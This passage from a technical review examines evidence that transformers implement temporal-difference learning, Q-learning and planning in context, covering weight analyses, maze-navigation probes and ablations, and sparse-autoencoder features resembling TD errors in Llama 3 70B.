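The researchers suggest that different layers take on slightly different roles. There is a simpler explanation for the last layer. Only the query column affects the output there, and its next-state features are all zero, so this block of Q multiplies zeros and nothing in training maintains it. That doesn't explain why the block had already started to fade in the middle layer.

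Whether TD emerged also depended on the task distribution. It didn't emerge when Wang, Blaser and colleagues kept either the features or the starting and transition probabilities fixed across tasks. In those cases, training can build facts about the environment into the weights, as it could in the two-step task.

A recurrent network trained the same way did not learn to evaluate policies from context. Its error fell during training but rose in tests as the context grew longer. The researchers prove that a purely linear recurrent network can't implement TD, because it only adds up its inputs and never multiplies one by another. They suspect that ordinary nonlinear recurrent networks can't either, but their evidence is weak. The network they tested had only four hidden units per layer, and w alone has four entries. The recurrent networks that tracked Bayesian beliefs in other studies were mostly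 much wider.

### Proofs about training

To explain why training leads to TD, Wang, Blaser and colleagues analyzed a single-layer network. They identified a set of weights that is invariant under the expected training update, so once the weights are in the set, the expected update keeps them there. The proof relies on symmetry. If reversing the sign of a feature gives an equally likely task, the parts of the update that would move the weights out of the set cancel on average.

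The proof shows that training could settle in this set, but not that training ever enters it. Even if it did, the transformer might not implement TD, because some members of the set also credit each reward to the state that follows it, and others output zero for every query.

The restriction to one layer is a serious limitation. Since w starts at 0, a single layer computes only the average of Rᵢφᵢ, multiplied by a step size, and never uses one value estimate to correct another. On the chain, its estimate for A is 0 because no information from B reaches A. The first step of an ordinary regression that predicts immediate rewards would give exactly the same result. In trained one-layer networks, the block of Q for the next state stayed near zero. The theorem thus covers a case in which TD can't be distinguished from simple reward prediction, while the experiments that show bootstrapping used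 two or more layers.

In *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Chandra and Zhang extended the analysis to many layers. They proved that TD weights are among the global minimizers of the training loss, whether the transformer is trained by TD or by Monte Carlo, which learns from complete returns instead of bootstrapped targets. They also proved that the estimates approach the true values as the number of layers grows.

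For these proofs, they changed the input. It lists every state once with its own one-hot feature (a vector with a single 1), and replaces the sampled next state with the average over all possible next states. If T is the matrix of transition probabilities and r the list of rewards, each layer then computes

w ← r + γTw.

This is the standard way to evaluate a policy when the environment is already known. With γ = 0.9, each layer shrinks the largest error by at least 10%, so about a fifth of the initial error could remain after 15 layers. Two layers would be enough for the two-state chain. But a network that receives T as input doesn't have to infer the transition probabilities from experience, which is a large part of what a meta-trained agent does in a new task.

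### How much the input layout provides

Even in the original experiments, the input layout makes the task much easier. Each column contains a state, its successor's features, already discounted, and the reward. These are the three parts of the TD error, so the network only has to learn to add two of them and subtract the third. An agent that receives states, actions and rewards one after another would first have to work out which ones belong together. A language model such as Llama, in which researchers have reported TD-like features, doesn't receive its input in these columns either.

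Linear attention further limits the algorithms the model can implement, because each layer can only add up products of its inputs. The training result shows which of the few algorithms possible with 162 weights works best. It is weaker evidence about a large transformer, which has many more ways to estimate values.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Attention*, bring the analysis closer to practice by keeping the softmax. Wang, Blaser and colleagues had already trained softmax networks and found that their value estimates stayed close to those of TD, but the estimates responded differently to changes in the query's features. That is understandable, since a softmax network's output is not a linear function of those features. Xie and colleagues instead derive the algorithm that such a network can implement exactly, which they call weighted softmax TD. For a state s, each layer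 computes

v(s) ← v(s) + Σₖ δₖ K(Sₖ, s),

where δₖ is the TD error for the transition out of Sₖ. The attention weight K is larger when the features of Sₖ and s are more alike. An error in one state therefore also changes the estimates for similar states.

Their input no longer includes the next state's features alongside each state. Instead, each column has two rows of working memory, one for the current value estimate and one for the discounted value estimate of the next state. A fixed operation copies each estimate into the column before it. The designers therefore still built in the link between successive states and reserved a place for each part of the TD error.

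The convergence proof requires that, for every state, the share of attention going to earlier visits to the same state exceed (1 + γ)/2, which is 95% when γ = 0.9. With two equally common states and one-hot features, the basic construction would reach only 73%. Making the features about 1.7 times larger would raise the share enough. The condition is sufficient for convergence, so a network that doesn't meet it may still converge.

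Xie and colleagues also prove that the constructed weights minimize a training loss in the limit of very long contexts and then many layers. This loss measures the size of the average TD training update, so it can't fall below zero. The result isn't specific to weighted softmax TD. Any other method that estimated every value exactly would also reach zero loss, because the TD errors of exact estimates average to zero. The limit is far from practical networks. With 15 layers and γ = 0.9, one term in the bound is a constant times roughly 10¹⁵ divided by the context length.

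The experiment used a three-layer network trained on 3,000 random versions of Boyan's chain, with five runs. Some weights were fixed so that the network couldn't overwrite the features or rewards. The learned weights added the reward to the discounted value estimate for the next state and subtracted the estimate for the current state, as TD requires. This pattern appeared only after attention had become fairly concentrated on matching states. The picture of the learned weights comes from the point in training when they best matched the construction, so it may overstate how closely the final network matched it.

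A transformer's depth need not limit how many TD updates it performs. In *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*, a linear-attention transformer performs one batch TD update with each token it generates, so it can keep improving its estimate by generating more tokens, without more layers.

### From estimating values to choosing actions

The networks above only evaluate a fixed policy. Control requires more than the TD(0) update, although many control algorithms include a TD error.

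Liang and Lai gave a linear-attention layer two such algorithms, SARSA and actor-critic. SARSA applies TD to pairs of states and actions, using the action the agent actually takes next. Actor-critic uses the TD error to improve both the critic, which estimates value, and the actor, a separate set of numbers that determines the policy.

Unlike Wang, Blaser and colleagues, they include the current weight vector w in the input. For SARSA, the network's weights turn the column containing w into (−w, w, 1). The dot product of this vector with a transition's features, discounted next features and reward gives the TD error δ in a single step. The layer then adds the average of αδφ to w and outputs the result. An external program uses the new w to choose actions, collects more transitions, and passes everything back to the network. The policy-improvement loop therefore runs outside the transformer,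 which computes one update at a time.

Liang and Lai also used a different training target. At each step, they calculated the correct SARSA update and trained the network to reproduce it by minimizing ½‖w_network − w_SARSA‖². The trained networks recovered the constructed weights and closely followed the exact algorithm on new decision processes, where their policies approached the best achievable returns. Wang, Chandra and Zhang argue that such a match is unsurprising when the training data come from the algorithm itself. The match shows that training can find the weights when the correct updates are supplied, whereas the policy-evaluation networks learned from rewards and their own value estimates.

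In return, Liang and Lai could prove that training converges to weights that implement SARSA exactly, provided the weights start close enough to a correct solution and the tasks are sufficiently varied. The proof is for gradient flow, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps. The result is stronger than proving that a set of weights is invariant, but it doesn't cover training from arbitrary random weights.

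Mo, Zhao and Kong (2026), in *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control*, added the comparison between actions that Q-learning requires. Q-learning updates its value estimate towards the reward plus the discounted value of the *best* next action, even if the agent took a different one. It can therefore learn a good policy from data that a poor policy produced. In their two-layer network, a softmax layer compares the possible next actions and a linear layer performs the update.

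A softmax can only approximate the choice of the best action. If two actions have estimated values of 1 and 0.5, the network uses a weighted average instead of the maximum, 1. This average is 0.87 at a temperature τ of 0.5 and 0.997 at 0.1. Lower temperatures make training harder, however. Mo and colleagues show that the number of steps needed near the solution grows in the worst case as 1/τ⁵, so lowering τ from 0.5 to 0.1 would multiply it by roughly 3,000.

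They trained only on the final update, and the comparison between actions still appeared in the first layer. But the target was again a calculated soft Q-learning update, the input listed every possible next action, and a fixed mask allowed each transition to attend only to its own candidates. As in Liang and Lai's setup, the input also included the current w.

In *RL²*, Duan and colleagues trained a network on the reward from its own actions, which neither of these control studies did. Such a network could learn to use TD errors, but it would also have to learn which quantities to store, how to compare actions and when to explore.

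## Probes and ablations in a transformer trained to navigate new mazes

Wang, Blaser and colleagues could identify TD learning from the weights of a network that had only 162 of them. A standard attention layer 512 numbers wide has about a million weights, too many to inspect directly, so researchers examine what the network stores and what stops working when they remove part of it. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan did this for a three-layer transformer of that width that chooses actions in mazes. They found neither the value estimates that a TD learner would need nor a route planned at the moment of choosing. They propose that the network works out much of the answer while processing its memories and stores the results in those memories.

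### The mazes and the attention mask

Experiments on rodents inspired Fang and Rajan's tasks. Some mazes are 5×5 grids, and others are binary trees with seven layers and 127 states. The network is a decision-pretrained transformer, trained to use a set of remembered transitions to output the optimal action in a query state.

Each state has an encoding, a vector that represents what an animal would sense at that place. The test mazes use encodings that did not appear in training, so the network can't have memorized which vector belongs to which position in a grid. It has to use the remembered transitions to work out how the places connect.

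The attention mask lets the query read the memory tokens, which are the network's internal vectors for the remembered transitions, but it doesn't let the memory tokens read the query. The network therefore computes the memory tokens without using the agent's current location. If a memory token contains part of a route, the network didn't build that part in response to the current query.

After a single reward in a new grid, the network earned close to the maximum return. It also took shortcuts, direct routes it had not experienced, in more than 60% of tests, compared with 2% expected by chance. Psychologists have long treated shortcuts as a sign that an animal has a map of its surroundings, but as in the two-step task, behavior that looks like planning can have other causes.

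### Testing for value estimates

If the maze network uses TD learning or Q-learning, a probe should be able to recover the value of each state, and these values should be lower for states that are more steps from the reward.

Fang and Rajan could decode value in grids, but the decoded quantity followed straight-line distance to the reward. Value usually falls as that distance grows, so the two are easy to confuse. Suppose one square is three squares to the right of the reward and another is two to the right and two up. If each move goes one square up, down, left or right, the first is three moves from the reward and the second is four, so the first has the higher value. But the second is closer in a straight line, at 2.83 squares rather than 3. A probe could therefore recover something close to value at most squares from a network that only represents positions and never estimates future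 reward.

Trees distinguish the two possibilities better, since the number of steps between two states depends on the branches that connect them. In trees, value was reliable only within two or three steps of the reward according to the paper's main text, or one or two according to an appendix. With the reward in the bottom layer of this maze, only five other states lie within three steps of it, and the farthest are 12 steps away. A value-based agent would also need usable estimates at the remaining 121 states, or at least at the neighbors it has to compare.

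These results are evidence against the transformer being a standard value learner. In grids, the probe succeeded but recovered the wrong quantity for such a learner. This is stronger evidence than a failed probe, which would be weak on its own.

### Testing for a route at decision time

A network could also choose an action by working out the route when it receives the query. It would retrieve a transition out of the current state, then one out of the next state, and continue until it reached the reward. This requires the memories of the states in between, and if the network can't use one of them, it can't finish working out that route.

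Fang and Rajan tested whether the network plans a route step by step at decision time. They used attribution to estimate how much each memory contributed to the chosen action, and they ablated attention to see which memories the network could do without. Neither method showed that the network needed the intermediate states on the path. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, their agreement is good evidence against this kind of planning.

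The strength of an ablation test also depends on the shape of the maze. A 5×5 grid has 70 shortest routes between opposite corners, so a planner that lost its memories along one route could often switch to another, which would make the test weak. The test would be stronger in a tree, where there is only one direct route between any two states and a planner that lost a step of it would have no alternative.

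The tests also concern what is needed once the query is available. Memory tokens can exchange information in earlier layers, so a token may already contain a result computed from several others when the query reads it. An intermediate state may therefore have contributed to the answer even if it is unnecessary to the query. Fang and Rajan's two proposed algorithms both avoid planning a route at decision time, but they differ in how much computation takes place in the memory tokens beforehand.

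### Computing an angle in grids

In grids, Fang and Rajan propose that the network computes the angle from the agent's position to the goal. The procedure has three steps:

1. The network uses the remembered transitions to place the states of the new maze on a spatial map. In support of this, Fang and Rajan found that its representations of different environments line up with one another, even though the environments have different sensory encodings.
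2. It locates the query state and the reward on that map. The high return after a single reward fits this step, since one rewarded memory is enough to identify the goal's position.
3. It computes the direction from the query to the goal and names the move that fits best. This step would explain why a probe for value picks up straight-line distance, and why the network doesn't need the memories in between.

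If the goal is three squares to the right and one up, the angle to it is about 18 degrees above horizontal, and the move closest to that angle is right. The agent can repeat this calculation after every move without storing a route.

A rough map is also enough for the method to produce perfect behavior in an open grid. There, a move lies on a shortest route whenever it points less than 90 degrees away from the goal. One of the four moves is always within 45 degrees of the estimated angle to the goal, so the closest move is still correct when the estimate is off by almost 45 degrees.

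The angle to the goal also accounts for the shortcuts. An agent that knows this angle can head straight for the goal across squares it has never crossed, without joining remembered transitions together. A shortcut in an open grid is therefore evidence of a map but not of a search over routes. If a wall stood between the agent and the goal, the angle would point into the wall, and the agent would need some other computation to get around it.

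### Tagging the critical path in trees

An angle is of little use in a tree, where two states next to each other in the bottom layer can be 12 steps apart. But the optimal policy is simple. The route from the top of the tree to a reward in the bottom layer passes through six junctions, and the agent has to choose left or right only at these six of the 127 states. At the 120 other states without the reward, it should go back towards the top.

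The network therefore needs to know whether its current state is on this critical path and, if so, which branch to take. Fang and Rajan propose that it prepares this information in its memory tokens:

1. The memory of the transition into the rewarded state identifies the end of the critical path.
2. The network tags the other remembered transitions that belong to the path, working backward from the goal.
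3. When the query arrives, it looks for a tagged memory of a transition out of the current state. If there is one, the network names the action in that memory. Otherwise it goes back.

Suppose the path from the top to the reward goes left, right, right, left, right, left. An agent that has gone left twice is off the path, finds no tagged memory for its state, and goes back to the previous junction. That junction is on the path, and a tagged memory there shows that the next turn is right. The agent doesn't need to know the four choices after that yet.

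Several of Fang and Rajan's findings support this account. They found that the memory tokens store intermediate results as well as raw experience, and that the network uses these results when it chooses. The mask prevents the tags from depending on the query. The account also explains how the network can choose correctly at states where value can't be decoded, and why the query doesn't need to read the rest of the path. The clearest further test would be to move a tag from the left-hand transition at a junction to the right-hand one, which should reverse the agent's choice there without changing its choices at the other five junctions.

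Working backward makes sense in a tree because each state has only one parent, so a program going up from the goal has no choices to make. Going down from the top, it has two options at every junction, with no indication of which is right. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) explains that finding the path from the top to a goal requires first finding the path from the goal to the top, then reversing it.

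*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann et al., 2024) describes another transformer that learned a similar method, but outside reinforcement learning. It trained on 150,000 trees, each written as a shuffled list of edges, and had to output the path from the root to a given goal. It was 99.7% accurate on 15,000 new trees. Correlational and causal tests suggest that it works from the goal up towards the root, one edge per layer. When the goal is too far from the root for this, it also works backward from other nodes in parallel and joins the resulting pieces of path.

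The maze network probably needs a similar mechanism. In a three-layer transformer, the query's last attention step uses the memories as they are after two layers. If each layer extended the tagged path by one transition, starting from the transition into the reward, three of the six transitions would be tagged by then. Joining pieces in parallel would cover more of the path, because two transitions linked in one layer can be linked to another pair in the next, but six transitions are still a lot for so few layers.

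For some histories, a much simpler computation would produce the same tags. If the memories come from one continuous walk that eventually reached the reward, and the network can tell their order, it could tag each visited state with the action the agent took when it last left that state before finding the reward. That action must be optimal, because the agent then reached the reward without returning to the state, and a tree has only one direct route between two states. This holds both at junctions on the critical path and in dead ends. The rule requires one lookup per state and doesn't link any transitions. An experimenter could rule it out by shuffling the memories, which would destroy their order but leave the map intact.

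### Whether a path worked out in advance is a plan

Fang and Rajan conclude that standard model-free and model-based accounts don't describe their network. For the tree mazes, it is debatable whether they have ruled out planning or only shown that it happens in an unexpected place.

Researchers distinguish two ways of using a model of the environment. According to *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a decision-time planner uses its model to improve its behavior while it interacts with the environment, whereas a background planner often uses its model to improve itself when it is not interacting. *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) compares these two uses of a learned model. It finds that classical versions of decision-time planning do worse than background planning,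 but modern versions do as well or better in some settings. Neither paper treats background planning as a lesser kind of planning, so the absence of a route at decision time doesn't show that an agent isn't planning.

Tagging resembles background planning in that the network does it without reference to a particular query. An agent can use the same tags from any of the 127 states, whereas a route computed for one query would help only in the states along it. Tagging is therefore efficient when an agent has to act many times in one maze.

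However, the fit isn't exact. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which probes for plans in agents that play the box-pushing game Sokoban, describes background planning as using a world model during training to learn a better policy or value function. The maze network's weights are frozen when it tags its memories, so only its activations change. "In advance" also describes what depends on what more than it describes timing, since a transformer can update its memory tokens and its query token side by side in the same forward pass. If a program stores the processed memories and reuses them, the work is done before later queries arrive, but if it reprocesses the whole history for each action, the tags appear at almost the same time as the decision. The algorithm is identical in both cases, so a definition of planning based on timing would classify it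 differently depending on how an engineer runs the network.

A more useful criterion is whether the network combines separate remembered transitions to compute which actions lead to the reward. Backward tagging would meet it, because the network would have to link remembered transitions between junctions and could compute new tags from the same memories if the reward moved. That is planning in a reasonable sense, even though the agent's final step is a lookup. The last-departure rule wouldn't meet the criterion, because it repeats a past action without computing where that action leads. The angle method wouldn't either, because it uses a map but never computes the consequences of a series of moves.

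Even backward tagging isn't search, since it doesn't generate several candidate plans and score them. It doesn't need to in a tree, which has only one direct route to the reward. A maze with loops would reveal more, because two tagged routes could lead from one junction to the reward. The network would then need some way to choose the shorter one, such as a record of distance in each tag. Such a record would be close to a value estimate, which Fang and Rajan could hardly find in trees.

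### How far the result depends on the set-up

Each proposed algorithm relies on a feature of its own mazes, open space in one case and unique routes in the other, so neither is likely to work in arbitrary environments. The two results show that the same architecture and training method can produce different solutions for different task distributions. This agrees with the finding that TD emerged in small transformers only when the tasks varied enough. The results are less informative about a network trained on a wide mixture of mazes, where a general planning method might be worthwhile.

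Each training label is the optimal action at one state, calculated by solving the maze beforehand, and the network only has to reproduce that action. Outer training therefore favors representing the rest of a route only if doing so helps the network predict the next move.

In trees, the training loss also gives little weight to the decisions that matter most. If every state without the reward is equally likely to be the query, a network that always answered "back" would be right 95% of the time, yet it would never reach a reward in the bottom layer. Training by reward would penalize this policy heavily. It might also lead to different internal computation, because the agent would have to explore, deal with the consequences of its earlier mistakes, and learn without being told the right move.

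Other designs have produced results that look more like conventional planning. In *Rapid Task-Solving in Novel Environments*, Ritter, Faulkner and colleagues (2020) gave agents a series of tasks in each unfamiliar environment, so that remembering its layout helped with later tasks. The agents had a module for processing stored experiences, and the paper reports that it learned a procedure similar to value iteration, which repeatedly updates each state's value from the values of the states it leads to. These agents did two to three times as well as the nearest alternative. In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) gave a meta-trained navigation agent the option of imagining sequences of its own actions before moving, and it learned to use that option. Both designs made planning easier to learn. Fang and Rajan's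 transformer had no separate planning module, and its labels reduced the need for one.

*A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, a preprint with public reviews in the journal *eLife*, trained recurrent networks to plan in known environments and found separate groups of activity patterns for different future times, so the network's state could represent a whole future path at once. That is much closer to the decision-time route that Fang and Rajan failed to find. But the networks' inputs specified which places would be rewarded at which future times. One reviewer objected that these inputs might already contain most of the planning, and another asked whether any recurrent network trained on fixed-length tasks would develop similar patterns. A similar concern applies to the maze transformer, because its labels contain the output of a planner.

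Fang and Rajan also drew their conclusions from one network. According to the main text, they trained five models and analyzed the best, but an appendix describes five random starting points at each of two dropout settings, which would make ten models. Choosing the best model is sensible for studying how a network can solve the task, but it doesn't show how often training leads to that solution. A model with a slightly lower score might tag its memories the same way but less reliably, or it might use the order of events instead. There doesn't seem to be a published replication that settles this.

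Dropout could particularly affect the ablation results. It randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which encourages the network to spread information over several places. A network trained this way might keep working when an experimenter blocks a memory it normally uses. Repeating the ablations on models from both dropout settings would show whether the intermediate states are unnecessary or the network has spare copies of the information they provide.

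## Temporal-difference signals inside a language model

Fang and Rajan found little trace of value estimates in a network that learned from solved mazes. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for such estimates in Llama 3 70B, a language model trained to predict text, not to earn reward. Llama can improve at a simple game described in its prompt even though its weights are frozen. Demircan and colleagues found internal features that resemble TD errors, and Llama did worse when they switched these features off. This is fairly good evidence for a signal related to prediction error, but much weaker evidence that Llama runs the TD update rule.

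### Three tasks written as text

One task is a simplified version of the two-step task. Llama picks Left or Right, sees an apple or an orange, picks Left or Right again, and receives points. Each pick always has the same result, so the task lacks the rare transitions of the standard version. Llama played 100 games of 30 episodes each. A random policy chose the actions in the first seven episodes so that the history contained some exploration. Llama scored well above chance and often found the best policy, while a model with 8 billion parameters from the same family scored roughly at chance.

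For the grid task, Demircan and colleagues trained 50 Q-learning agents to walk from a fixed start to a fixed goal in a 5×5 grid, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other move. Llama read each agent's history as text and predicted the agent's next action instead of choosing actions itself.

The graph task has no rewards. A random walk visits 15 nodes, each named after an unrelated object, and Llama predicts the next name. The nodes form three communities of five, and every node has four neighbors.

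### Q-learning against simpler accounts

Demircan and colleagues fitted several learning models to Llama's choices in the two-step task and compared their negative log-likelihoods, where a lower number means a better fit. Q-learning scored 2,729, and a myopic version, which ignores future rewards, scored 2,864. A model that repeats frequent actions scored 5,745, which is worse than chance.

The gap between Q-learning and the myopic model is statistically reliable (p = 0.001) but small. Q-learning gave each of Llama's choices about 2–3% more probability on average. The myopic model is also a weak baseline. Because the first pick never earns points, the model predicts no preference between Left and Right there. Any model that links the first pick to later points could do better, including one that remembers where each pick leads and plans ahead. Demircan and colleagues didn't fit such a planner.

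Demircan and colleagues also tested a "look-up" model, which favors whatever action the agent took in the same state during its best episode so far. In the two-step task, Q-learning fitted Llama's choices better than the look-up model did. In the 5×5 grid, however, the look-up model and Llama made very similar predictions, because the Q-learning agents settle into a fixed route that is easy to copy. The researchers therefore built a 7×7 grid with a random starting position in each episode. There the look-up model stayed near chance while Llama still learned to predict the agents' actions, so copying the best episode cannot fully explain Llama's predictions.

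They also tested whether Llama used the rewards in the grid task. Llama predicted the same actions less accurately when they replaced the rewards with random ones. Removing the rewards made no difference while the agents were still exploring, but it made Llama's later predictions worse. The rewards therefore contribute to the predictions, although much of Llama's success could still come from recognizing repeated sequences.

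### Finding a TD error among thousands of numbers

Llama represents each token (a word or part of one) as a vector of 8,192 numbers, the residual stream, to which each of its 80 blocks of layers adds something. One number can play a part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to separate these concepts by rewriting a vector h as a sum of a few learned directions:

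h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Each feature zᵢ is zero or positive and states how strongly direction dᵢ is present. Training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + β(Σ zᵢ)²,

where ĥ is the reconstruction. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second pushes most features to zero. Researchers hope that each remaining feature then corresponds to one interpretable quantity, but the training objective doesn't guarantee this.

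Demircan and colleagues trained a separate SAE for every block and task. For each SAE, they correlated the features with the Q-values and TD errors of a Q-learning model and picked the best match. In the two-step task, the feature that best matched the TD error was in block 34, with a correlation of 0.58, or about a third of the variance. In the grid task, features reached correlations of at least 0.75 from block 40 onward. Features that matched Q-values also became clearer over successive blocks.

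As in the two-state chain, a TD error can occur without a reward, such as when Llama is shown an orange and the best action there is worth more than expected. To create clear errors with and without a reward, Demircan and colleagues ran versions of the task in which the rewards or the transitions changed halfway through. The feature in block 34 jumped along with the TD error after both kinds of change, which is evidence that it doesn't only track how far the game has progressed.

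The size of the two-step correlation deserves some caution. This analysis averages the TD error over the last four transitions, which span two episodes. Demircan and colleagues chose four because it "gave a good behavioral and representational fit", so they partly tuned the target to the activations it was meant to explain. Picking the best of many features also raises the correlation. The rival signals went through the same selection, so comparisons between signals are more informative than any single correlation.

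### Switching the features off

Demircan and colleagues then tested whether Llama uses these features. Before each choice in the two-step task, they replaced the activations in block 34 with the SAE's reconstruction, setting the TD feature to zero. Llama earned significantly less reward, and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Switching off the feature least correlated with the TD error did not make its choices look less like Q-learning. Since this control used the same SAE, errors in the reconstruction can't explain the difference.

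They also multiplied the feature by −10, which reverses and amplifies it. Correlations with both Q-values and TD errors fell substantially in later blocks. This is consistent with the model using TD errors to compute Q-values, but such an extreme edit may also disrupt unrelated computations.

In the grid task, switching off four TD features in four different blocks made Llama significantly worse at predicting actions, while switching off control features made very little difference. In the graph task, switching off one feature in block 64 reduced accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. Guessing among the 15 nodes would give 6.7%, so Llama lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. Switching off the feature also distorted the communities in the next block. But correlations with the TD error recovered quickly in later blocks, so Llama either had another copy of the signal or could compute it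 again.

The control features are a weak point because a feature with almost no correlation to the TD error might be inactive most of the time, and switching it off would then change little regardless of what it represents. A better control would be an equally active feature that tracks something else.

Demircan and colleagues showed that removing the signal makes performance worse, but none of these experiments tests the update rule. One test would be to add 3 to the error after Llama picks Left and sees an orange. If Llama runs Q-learning, it should then become more likely to pick Left next time, by a predictable amount, while its choices after the orange stay the same. Llama can also look back at the whole history before each choice, so it could recompute values each time instead of storing and updating them. In the small transformers that learned TD, researchers could settle such questions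 by reading the weights. Demircan and colleagues do not identify the circuit in Llama that produces the features.

### TD error, surprise, or a marker for the current node

Surprise is the most obvious alternative to TD error. If Llama expects 6 points, receiving 9 gives an error of +3 and receiving 3 gives −3, but both outcomes may be equally surprising. A learner whose estimates start at zero will mostly make positive errors when the points are positive, so the two signals are hard to tell apart early in the two-step task. Demircan and colleagues compared TD error with surprise only in the graph task, which has no rewards.

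There, the TD error belongs to a different kind of prediction. The successor representation M lists, for each node, how often the walk is expected to visit every other node in the future, with distant visits discounted. If T contains the probabilities of moving between nodes, then

M = I + γT + γ²T² + …

TD learning can estimate M by treating each visit as a reward. Demircan and colleagues found that Llama's features correlated more strongly with M (0.62) than with T (0.49). The difference was larger for the errors, with a correlation of 0.60 for the TD error and only 0.18 for surprise, which is based on the estimated probability of the next node. A different similarity measure, applied directly to the activations without an SAE, gave the same ranking.

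These numbers rule out a simple surprise signal in the graph task, but they don't establish TD learning. The identity matrix I in the formula gives M an extra 1 for the current node, where T has a zero because the walk never stays in place. A feature that only marked the current node would therefore match M better than T. The TD error for M also includes a 1 for the current node, but the surprise signal doesn't. A useful additional control would remove the current node's identity from the activations before comparing them with either signal.

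Llama's accuracy doesn't require knowledge of the whole graph either. With four equally likely neighbors, the highest possible accuracy is 25%, and always naming any one of them achieves it. Llama could name a neighbor by finding an earlier visit to the current node and copying the node that followed.

This is the core of a dispute about similar experiments. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025), Park and colleagues gave language models random walks on grids and rings, and the models' representations came to mirror the shape of the graph. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simpler explanation. An induction circuit is a group of attention heads that predicts B after A if B followed A earlier in the text. On a random walk, this always gives a valid next step. In the same paper, switching off these heads substantially reduced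 performance, and mixing the representations of neighboring nodes once, starting from random vectors, recreated the graph's shape. This mixing resembles the first two terms of M, so a representation could look like M without any TD learning.

Induction may be only part of the explanation. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) mixed walks from two competing graphs and found that a model's activations represented both graphs at the same time, in separate directions. Copying late-layer activations from one run into another transferred almost all of the preference for one graph. They conclude that the model probably infers the graph structure and uses induction circuits in parallel. Neither mechanism requires a TD error.

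Demircan and colleagues also didn't include a Bayesian learner among their candidates. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that linear probes can recover Bayesian beliefs about hidden states from the activations of ordinary language models. In experiments on 40 random processes, the probes recovered these beliefs better than they would if the models tracked only next-token probabilities, and the advantage varied between processes as the theory predicted. Comparing Llama's TD features with changes in a Bayesian learner's expected reward would be a more demanding test than comparing them with myopic learning and look-up.

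### Doubts about sparse autoencoders

Later criticism of SAEs is directly relevant to this method. *Priors in Time* (Lubana et al., 2026) found that existing SAEs performed poorly at tasks such as identifying boundaries between events and separating slow-moving information from new information. According to the paper, standard SAEs implicitly assume that the concepts in a text are independent from one moment to the next, but a language model's representations are strongly correlated over time and change character as the context grows.

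Values and averaged TD errors also depend on what came before. An SAE that ignores this might split one value signal into several features or merge it with general progress through the game. This makes the label "TD feature" less certain, although the interventions still changed Llama's behavior. Demircan and colleagues also acknowledge that their SAEs are specific to each task, so they haven't shown that the same feature carries prediction errors across different problems.

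### Evidence from other models

Demircan and colleagues repeated most of their analyses on Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B. The grid and graph results and the correlations with TD errors in the two-step task were similar. But neither model performed the two-step task as well as Llama, and Q-learning described their choices less well. A model can therefore contain a feature that correlates with TD errors without using it to choose well. The published replications do not include tests of switching features off.

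In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for similar signals in models solving math problems. They defined value as the chance that the model will reach the correct answer, and estimated it by having the model finish each partial solution several times. If a paragraph raises this chance from 0.3 to 0.8, its TD error is 0.5, ignoring discounting. In two Qwen models trained by reinforcement learning, they could predict TD errors from a small fraction of the numbers in the hidden state. In their examples, one neuron's activation rose at key steps and fell at mistakes, which is expected of a signed error but not of surprise.

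Xu and colleagues also switched off the 1% of neurons in one layer that were most useful for predicting value. Accuracy on math problems fell from 75.2% to 37.0%, but factual recall barely changed. Switching off random neurons had little effect. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, partly because the selected neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations. The models also received no rewards while solving a problem, so a signal that tracks their progress doesn't show that they learn from rewards in context, which is the ability studied in Llama.

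Language models can learn from rewards in more complex settings than Llama's small games. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave models a numerical score after each answer and included all previous answers and scores in the next prompt. The answers improved as this history grew, even when the model scored its own answers. TD learning could explain the improvement, but so could imitation of the highest-scoring answers.

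Reading a value from a model isn't enough to explain its choices. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on two Qwen2.5 models and GPT-OSS-20B as the models moved through partly hidden grids. The probes could identify the best action even when a known obstacle required a detour, so they weren't just reading distance to the goal. But in 34–58% of the situations tested, the probe identified the best action while the model ranked a worse one higher. In less than 2%, the model ranked the best action highest and the probe missed it.

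Pushing the activations along the probe's direction had limited and inconsistent effects. Luo and colleagues learned how activations naturally change when action values change, then added that change to the model's activations. This influenced the model's choices more reliably, especially in later layers. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports a similarly weak effect on a model's actions from editing its beliefs about opponents in games such as simplified poker.

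## Probes for planning and search in game-playing and maze agents

Studies of agents that play the box-pushing game Sokoban give much better evidence that a network uses what a probe finds than Luo and colleagues' experiments do. However, these agents aren't meta-trained. They practice on many levels of one game whose rules never change, so training can build the rules into the weights and the agents don't need to learn them while playing. The studies therefore show what training by reward can build inside a network, but not what meta-trained agents contain.

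### What the researchers mean by planning

The usual definition of planning requires a model of the environment, so it is hard to apply to a network built without one. Bush, Chung and colleagues therefore use a looser definition in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions, and an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences by any method, and is influenced by them when it acts. This definition covers decision-time planning but not background planning.

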